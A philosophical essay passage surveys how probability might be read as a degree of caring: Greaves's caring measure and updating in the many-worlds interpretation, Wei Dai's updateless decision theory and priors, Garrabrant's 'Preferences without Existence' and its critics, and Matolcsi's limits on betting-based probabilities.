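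Wallace also argues that the exceptions are rare and contrived. Another of his examples is quantum Russian roulette, in which a selfish agent accepts a bet because she will die instantly and painlessly in every branch where she would lose. Even if accepting the bet were rational, it would have no bearing on the experiments physicists use to test quantum theory. This argument may be enough to keep the weighted sum as a guide for everyday choices, but it does not show that agents with other preferences are irrational.

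Price also questions the weights themselves. In a single world, we discount an unlikely victim because we are confident that he will not exist. A victim in a low-weight branch certainly exists, so Greaves needs a number that justifies discounting him just as much. She suggests that there is "less of" a successor with a low weight, although he is no less real. Price does not see why this should make the successor's suffering matter less. He adds that her argument against Egalitarianism affects only those who count branches. Someone could instead hold that every result that will occur has a claim on their concern, without assigning numbers.

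### Learning from frequencies

Physicists believe quantum theory largely because the frequencies they observe match the Born rule. If 70 of 100 atoms turn out to be "down", this supports a theory that gives "down" a chance of 0.7 over one that gives it a chance of 0.5. But in the many-worlds interpretation every sequence of results occurs in some branch, including 100 "ups" in a row. If the branch weights measure only concern, it is not clear why seeing 70 "downs" should support the interpretation.

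Greaves first considers a rule she calls *Naive Conditionalization*, which treats every result as certain to occur if many worlds is true. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 in many worlds and 0.5 in a single-world theory. The weights in many worlds and the chances in the single-world theory are both 0.3 for "up" and 0.7 for "down". If she sees "up", the naive rule raises her credence in many worlds to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or about 0.77. If she sees "down", it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or about 0.59. She would become more confident in many worlds whatever she saw, and Greaves considers this sufficient reason to reject the rule.

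Greaves's own rule, *Extended Conditionalization*, applies Bayes' rule to quasi-credences. Branch weight then plays the role that chance plays in a single-world theory. In the example, each result's branch weight under many worlds equals its chance under the single-world theory, so Alice's credences stay at 0.5. If she instead compares many worlds with a theory that gives "down" a chance of 0.5, then 70 "downs" in 100 measurements multiply the odds in favour of many worlds by about 3,700, while 50 "downs" divide them by about 6,100.

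This gives the result that physicists want, but a weight of concern should not ordinarily affect belief in this way. Suppose the woman in the storm example is considering two theories that make damage to her house equally likely, but money would be worth three times as much to her after the damage if the first theory is true as it would if the second is true. When the damage occurs, she has no reason to become more confident in the first theory, although she now has more at stake if it is true. Two many-worlds theories may likewise agree that "down" is certain to occur and disagree only about its weight. If the weight is just a degree of concern, seeing "down" seems to be no evidence for either theory. Albert has raised the related objection that the decision-theoretic argument covers how people should act if they already accept the many-worlds interpretation, but the observed frequencies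 are supposed to help them decide whether to accept it.

In an earlier paper, Greaves used bets to defend updating. If Alice's betting quotients on results match her caring measure, and she changes her credences other than by Bayes' rule, she is open to a Dutch book that leaves her worse off in every branch. But Greaves worried that this argument did not work against someone who treated the result as irrelevant and did not change their credences.

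Her later paper treats updating as a decision. Before the measurement, Alice must choose which credences to adopt after each result. She cannot choose different credences for a "down" branch in many worlds and a "down" result in a single world, because she could not tell them apart.

We can see what depends on the caring measure by working out the most accurate policy. Let p be Alice's credence in many worlds, w the weight of "down" if it is true, and v the chance of "down" in a rival single-world theory. Suppose she measures inaccuracy by squared error and cares about her successors' accuracy in proportion to branch weight. If someone who sees "down" adopts a credence r in many worlds, the expected penalty is

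p × w × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × v × r²,

which is lowest when

r = p × w / (p × w + (1 − p) × v).

This is Extended Conditionalization. If Alice instead cared equally and fully about the accuracy of every successor, w would be 1, and the same calculation would give Naive Conditionalization. The two rules differ in how much each successor's mistakes count, much as averaging Beauty's errors gave the halfer's credence and adding them up gave the thirder's. A realist about belief may object that evidence should not depend on whose errors Alice minds most, but if every result occurs, anyone who rejects the caring measure still needs another way to decide how strongly each result supports the theory.

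In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) try to give an account of evidence that does not assume that any branching theory is true, which they regard as essential because the evidence for quantum mechanics is itself in question. On their account, statistical evidence can support a branching theory in the same way it supports a theory with chances. Dawid and Thebault (2014) argue that Deutsch and Wallace's approach is not empirically viable, and examine Greaves and Myrvold's proposal, which they describe as giving branches primitive weights that are not probabilities. If we can learn such weights from frequencies, we may not need to derive their importance from rational choice. Without a way to learn them, deriving their importance does not help someone who has yet to accept the theory.

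The physicist Adrian Kent has questioned whether frequencies could reveal such weights. Suppose a universe divides in two every time someone presses a button, with a 0 on the screen in one branch and a 1 in the other, and the branches have no weights. After ten presses there are 1,024 successors, of whom 11 have seen at least nine 1s. If those 11 reason as Greaves and Myrvold suggest, they may wrongly infer that branches with a 1 have a high weight. A defender of this reasoning can reply that chance theories also allow misleading runs of results, which are merely improbable. In a universe with weights, the misled successors would have a low total weight, but this is reassuring only if we already have a reason to care less about branches of low weight.

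Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, looks for the missing connection in the period after a measurement but before anyone reads the result. Alice's successors are then in different branches but do not yet know which, so each has a self-locating credence. If each successor's credence that she is in the "down" branch is 0.7, seeing "down" can support the theory by Bayes' rule. The 0.7 would then be a degree of belief, and we would need a reason why a successor's belief about where she is should match the weight Alice gave to the "down" successor's interests before the branches divided.

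## Probability as how much one cares about a possible world

Greaves's caring measure applies only to the branches of a quantum universe, and Alice still needs ordinary credences about which physical theory is true. Some contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, have suggested that such credences also measure how much an agent cares about each possible world. On this view, calling a world improbable means caring little about what happens in it.

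### Wei Dai's four readings

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, each a complete history of everything that happens. Observations rule out some of these histories, but an agent needs weights before it has observed anything. Wei Dai considers four accounts of what the weights could mean and finds each arbitrary in some way.

| What is real | What a world's weight measures | Wei Dai's difficulty |
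|---|---|---|
| One world | belief that this world is the real one | it seems arbitrary which world is real, and we know nothing about how it came to be the real one |
| All worlds | belief that one is in this world | before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights cannot all be equal |
| All worlds, to different degrees | how real this world is | it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we have no information about the degrees |
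| All worlds | how much one cares about this world | it seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about |

The weights cannot all be equal if there is a possible world for every whole number. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. One commenter proposed spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range instead, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. But whether the spread is even depends on how we label the worlds. If we replace each label x with x², the worlds labelled from 0 to 0.5 are relabelled from 0 to 0.25. They have half the weight if we spread it evenly over the old labels, but a quarter if we spread it evenly over the new ones.

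A popular alternative favours simple worlds. It weights each world by the chance that a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, would print that world's history if fed random bits. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of producing that program, so worlds that short programs can generate get more weight. Predicting the future by updating these weights is called *Solomonoff induction*.

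However, the length of a program depends on the machine. Suppose one machine needs 10 bits to describe world A and 13 to describe world B, while another needs 13 for A and 10 for B. The first gives A eight times the weight of B, and the second does the reverse. Wei Dai asks how an agent that has observed nothing could know which machine to use. One answer is that evolution built useful information into our genes. But if evolution works like Bayesian updating, it too must have started from some prior.

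Wei Dai leans towards interpreting a prior as how much one cares about each possible world. He finds an arbitrary prior easiest to accept on this reading, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values, though he concedes that this may only add another hard problem to the many we already have about values. His argument assumes that a prior should represent total ignorance. De Finetti and Savage instead required each person's probabilities to be consistent and let people start from different ones. Someone who agrees with them can accept an arbitrary prior as a belief without reinterpreting it as concern.

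### Policies and fixed weights

Wei Dai also likes the caring reading because it fits *updateless decision theory*, which he had proposed earlier in 2009. An updateless agent does not revise its probabilities and then choose an act. It chooses a *policy*, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Writing m(w) for the weight of world w and u(π, w) for the utility of following policy π in that world, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

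Σ m(w) × u(π, w).

The weights m(w) never change. An observation tells the agent which part of the policy to carry out.

Suppose there are two worlds, one stormy and one calm, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A barometer falls with a chance of 0.9 in the stormy world and 0.2 in the calm one. Closing the shutters has a utility of 5 in both worlds, while leaving them open has a utility of 0 in the stormy world and 8 in the calm one. There are four policies.

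| If the barometer falls | If it stays steady | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| close | close | 5.00 |
| close | leave open | 6.24 |
| leave open | close | 3.56 |
| leave open | leave open | 4.80 |

The best policy is to close the shutters only if the barometer falls. An agent who updates by Bayes' rule does the same. If the barometer falls, the probability of the stormy world rises to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, so leaving the shutters open is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, compared with 5 for closing them. If the barometer stays steady, the probability of the stormy world drops to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, and leaving them open is worth about 7.4.

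The two methods agree because a policy's value is a sum with a separate term for each observation. The term for a falling barometer is 0.36 times the utility in the stormy world plus 0.12 times the utility in the calm one. Dividing this term by 0.48 gives the updated expected utility without changing which action is best.

For the updateless agent, the stormy world still has a weight of 0.4 after the barometer falls, and 0.75 is that world's share of the weight that her present choice can affect. One commenter on Wei Dai's post similarly suggested that a probability combines how much one cares about a world with how much one can influence it. The commenter's example was an altruist who sees a coin land tails, and so must be nearly certain of tails, but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads.

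The methods can disagree when an action in one world affects the other. Suppose that in the stormy world someone asks the agent for 1 unit of utility, and that in the calm world a reliable predictor gives her 10 units if she would have given up the 1 unit in the stormy world. An updating agent who knows she is in the stormy world keeps her unit. The policy of giving it up is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, so the updateless agent gives it up.

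Updateless decision theory does not require reading probabilities as degrees of caring, and Wei Dai claims only that the two fit well together. It is natural to describe the updateless agent as still caring about the calm world, although she knows she isn't in it. But she might instead believe that only one world is real and be carrying out the plan that looked best before she knew which.

### Preferences without existence

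Scott Garrabrant developed the caring reading in a 2014 post called "Preferences without Existence". He starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's argument in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) that if a physical reality exists independently of humans, then our world is a mathematical structure, given a sufficiently broad definition of mathematics. Garrabrant assumes that all such structures exist, and that no fact makes some of them more real or more probable than others. He explains in the comments on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) that he therefore has to weight them himself.

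Garrabrant gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions, and denies that this is favouritism. He models a universe as an infinite string of bits that encodes a computing machine. Suppose the first bits of each string are a program and the rest make no difference. One string in 1,024 begins with a given 10-bit program, and about one in a million begins with a given 20-bit program. If we treat all strings equally, the world with the 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of the world with the 20-bit program. Garrabrant considers this weighting the closest he can get to caring about all worlds equally, though it depends on how the strings encode the worlds. If he learned that there was an objective measure, he would adopt it in place of his own weights, instead of multiplying the two.

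In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant considers a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. On his view, this means he cares nine times as much about futures with heads as about futures with tails. As with any concern weight, he need not hope for heads. If so, the gambler who cared nine times as much for each head and the man who was sure of the coin's bias differ only in how we describe them.

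This seems to imply that nobody's beliefs can be wrong, since people with different beliefs just care about different worlds. Garrabrant tries to avoid this conclusion with an analogy to values. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they want because they think it will lead to something else they want. Similarly, a *terminal belief* is a basic weighting of worlds, such as a preference for simple ones, and an *instrumental belief* is one a person holds because they think it follows from their terminal beliefs. Instrumental beliefs can be wrong because the person may be mistaken about what follows.

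Suppose a reader assumes that Garrabrant's coin is fair because most coins are. The reader has a terminal belief in some form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better, and infers that this coin will behave like others. But the reader has overlooked that Garrabrant chose the coin for a thought experiment. Garrabrant can call the belief that the coin is fair mistaken because it does not follow from the reader's own weights and evidence. He cannot make this criticism of a terminal belief in Occam's razor, or of a terminal rejection of it.

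The distinction covers many ordinary errors, such as neglecting evidence or miscalculating, but only failures to follow one's own weights count as errors. It also depends on facts about what logically follows from what. When a commenter asked whether Garrabrant cared equally about worlds where the 10,000th digit of π is 3 and worlds where it is 7, he replied that uncertainty about logic still has ordinary probabilities. He treats only uncertainty about one's location among the worlds as a matter of values. On this view, a person who offers the same odds on a digit of π and on a lottery draw is expressing a belief about the digit but, with the lottery, how much they care about the possible worlds.

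Garrabrant is open to the idea that logically inconsistent worlds also exist. If they do, he would treat uncertainty about logic as concern too. That would weaken his account of error, because whether an inference is correct might also depend on which worlds a person cares about.

### Caring only about worlds that go well

If we can choose how much weight to give each possible world, we may be tempted to favor the pleasant ones. One commenter on Wei Dai's post saw no reason to endorse a view of reality in which the world may kill him when he could endorse one in which everything works out.

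Wei Dai argues that thinking something does not make it true, and that people should still reason carefully to satisfy their preferences. He asks a commenter whether, given a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, he would put all his money into lottery tickets. Someone who cared only about the worlds in which a particular ticket wins a million dollars would pay almost a million dollars for it, and would be ruined in all the others. Anyone who refuses to do this already cares about the worlds where the ticket loses.

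The commenter also argued that infinitely many worlds go well without his effort, so he need not worry about the difficult ones. But a world that goes well whatever he does adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so his decisions must depend on worlds where his choices make a difference.

Wei Dai also doubts that wishful thinkers have unusual priors. He thinks part of the brain rewards them for expecting good experiences, even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning, so they misjudge what their own priors imply. This would make most wishful thinking an error in Garrabrant's sense. Wei Dai compares deliberately changing one's weights to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility. A person has to judge the change by their current weights, and by those weights it would lead to bad decisions.

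These replies explain why few people think wishfully on purpose, and why someone with ordinary weights has no reason to start. But they give no reason to stop to a person who already cares only about the worlds where the ticket wins. Telling that person that tickets almost always lose requires a measure over worlds, and Garrabrant says there isn't an objective one.

### Differences of fact and differences of taste

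The commenter also complained that, on the caring reading, a creationist and a rational atheist would differ only in taste. Wei Dai accepts that choosing the initial weights would become a question for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is. But he adds that preferences are not completely arbitrary, since moral philosophers have arguments about what to value, though these are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality.

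Daniel Kokotajlo pressed the point in the discussion of Benya's post, after trying for some time to believe a view like Garrabrant's. He imagines a universe so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and a man who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. The man could defend his belief by saying he cares most about the copies of himself whose solar systems contain such a teapot. Kokotajlo asks whether Garrabrant's defence of simplicity is any better.

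Garrabrant concedes that there is no objective difference. He compares his preference for simple worlds to his view that killing is wrong. He knows of no objective principle that would convince everyone that killing is bad, but from his point of view it really is bad, and would still be bad if he changed his mind. In the same way, simple worlds really are more important from his point of view.

Kokotajlo concludes that Garrabrant gets no credit for agreeing with common sense about what to do, since nearly any theory of what exists can yield the same decisions if we choose suitable weights. This seems right, because under Baccelli's identity a change in concern weights can cancel any change in probabilities that leaves the same states possible. Agreement in decisions is therefore weak evidence for a theory that leaves the weights free.

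Kokotajlo also suspects that Garrabrant does not really value simplicity and only wishes he did, for the sake of an elegant theory. He predicts that Garrabrant would go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved there was an objective measure favouring simple ones. Garrabrant agrees that he would adopt the objective measure, but says that his own weights were always his best attempt at treating worlds equally.

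In another of Kokotajlo's examples, society is split over which measure of simplicity to use, and the two sides expect different results from a huge particle collider. On Garrabrant's view, this is an ethical disagreement that the experiment cannot resolve. When the result comes in, the losing side can say that they turned out to live in a more complicated world and never predicted otherwise.

The experiment can still bring their decisions closer together. Suppose one side's weights favour theory A over theory B by 9 to 1, the other's favour B by 9 to 1, and the result is 1,000 times as likely under B. After the experiment, both sides can affect only worlds that contain this result. B now has about 99.1 per cent of the remaining weight for the first side and 99.99 per cent for the second, so they will agree about nearly every later choice that depends on which theory is true. If the weights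 were beliefs and B were true, the experiment would show that the first side had been wrong to favour A, but it does not show this when the weights measure how much each side cares about a world.

Wei Dai makes a similar point about simplicity in the same discussion. As he sees it, the original case for Solomonoff induction was that its prior is not too different from the right prior, if the right prior is computable, so their predictions converge with enough evidence. He suggests that human concern may likewise have to resemble such a prior, because a brain holds finite information and cannot distribute its concern over worlds in too strange a way. He warns against concluding that people do or should care more about simple worlds, and thinks we first need to better understand what it means to have certain values. Eventual convergence also offers little help to people who must act before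 they have enough evidence.

### Whether all the worlds exist

Wei Dai and Garrabrant's version of the caring interpretation assumes that all the worlds are real. If only one is real, the weights on the others measure concern for worlds that do not exist, so it is more natural to treat the weights as beliefs about which world is real.

The assumption also makes it hard to learn from experience. One commenter on Wei Dai's post noted that his coins had landed heads about half the time, and asked whether such regularities would still mean anything. Benya explains that if every possible experience occurs somewhere, people who see an orderly world cannot infer that they live in a simple one, because far more complicated worlds have also looked orderly so far. If they care more about simple worlds, they are still right to act as if they live in one, although most people who reason this way will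 be mistaken.

Another commenter objected that most complicated worlds do not look orderly, so we should be very surprised to see order, and any theory that predicts order would have a large advantage. Garrabrant's multiverse has no measure, so it does not make an orderly experience more likely than a chaotic one. He uses his weights to decide which worlds to act for, but like the caring measure, they do not obviously determine what he should expect to see.

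Someone might also be unsure whether the multiverse exists. Even Tegmark leaves its extent open, since he hypothesizes that only computable and decidable structures exist. A credence of 0.5 that all possible worlds exist cannot be a degree of concern for one of those worlds, because it is about whether the others are real. Such credences are hard to do without, as an exchange between Benya and Garrabrant shows. Benya argued that, even if there is a true measure on worlds, no single guess about it should have a probability of more than one half. Garrabrant answered that, if there is one, it is reasonably likely to put all its weight on a single universe. Both seem to be discussing how likely something is to be true. Garrabrant could treat these as cases of logical uncertainty, which keeps its ordinary probabilities, but then some of our most basic beliefs about what exists would not be degrees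 of concern.

### Where bets stop defining a probability

David Matolcsi used an example about forgotten chocolate to show how Beauty's betting odds depend on her view of repeated experiences. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he concludes more generally that probabilities are useful for everyday questions but don't work for questions about simulations, anthropics and the supernatural.

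He finds it appealing to say that probabilities are just subjective credences, but he is looking for a definition on which a friend who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot was in the next room would be wrong. He would not treat the friend's belief as a difference of taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate ice cream.

One candidate is whatever Solomonoff induction recommends. Matolcsi objects that this assumes a computer program produced everything we see. If trustworthy aliens told us they had a device that could determine whether any given program would ever stop, which no program can do, it would be strange to give their claim a probability of zero. The friend could also choose a universal Turing machine with "Bigfoot is next door" built into its language, which would make that hypothesis very simple.

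Another problem is that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of people who seem to live at a crucial time in history, Solomonoff induction may imply that we are probably in one. The probability of rain when we step outside would then depend heavily on what the simulators intend.

The other candidate is betting odds. Money is a poor prize because its value varies with the state. For example, someone might prefer a bet that pays a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to one that pays ten dollars if there is, even if they think hyperinflation quite likely. Matolcsi suggests a prize that seems to avoid this problem, a happy planet that appears far away and that nothing on Earth affects. He can then measure his probability of hyperinflation by comparing a bet on it with a bet on a random number, as Beauty did with the chocolate.

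This fails when the question is whether we are in a simulation, because we have to decide whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in a simulation, and values a simulated planet a tenth as much as a real one. If the planet would appear in her own world, betting that she is in a simulation is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A planet that appears whenever the random number is below r is worth r × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.55r. She is indifferent between the two when r is about 0.09. If the planet would appear outside any simulation, she is indifferent when r is 0.5.

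The number of alien civilizations raises a similar problem, because an extra planet may be worth less in a universe that is already full of life. One commenter suggested betting for a fixed amount of utility instead of a planet. That would work if we already knew how to compare utility inside and outside a simulation, but that comparison was in doubt.

Some people think probability involves more than betting, since we also anticipate events and are surprised by them. Matolcsi replies that anticipating an event means betting time on thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means losing such a bet. But how much time an event deserves depends on how much it matters as well as how likely it is. The woman in the storm example may spend hours planning for damage she thinks has a 10 per cent chance, and no time on a 30 per cent chance that a neighbour will repaint his fence. She would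 not be very surprised to see the fence repainted, even though she had not planned for it.

For questions about rain or hyperinflation, Matolcsi still defines probability in terms of far-away planets, assuming that we are not in a simulation and that the world is purely material. These probabilities are useful because they apply to many decisions. Someone who knows how they would bet on rain in this way can use the same number to decide whether to carry an umbrella or invest in farmland.

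When a question makes no sense under those assumptions, he declines to give a probability and asks what decision depends on the answer. For example, he won't give a probability that Jesus rose from the dead, but says he mostly acts as if Jesus was an ordinary man. A commenter thought he should refine the theory of probability instead of giving it up, since a problem with one kind of prior or bet need not affect all of them.

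Matolcsi's approach still requires him to weigh what happens in some worlds against what happens in others. If he carries an umbrella, he helps the versions of himself who will meet rain and inconveniences the versions who will not. He does not expect an objective answer to how much each group should count. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post in the same series, he denies that there is an objective morality but holds that some ways of making moral decisions are better than others according to his own values.
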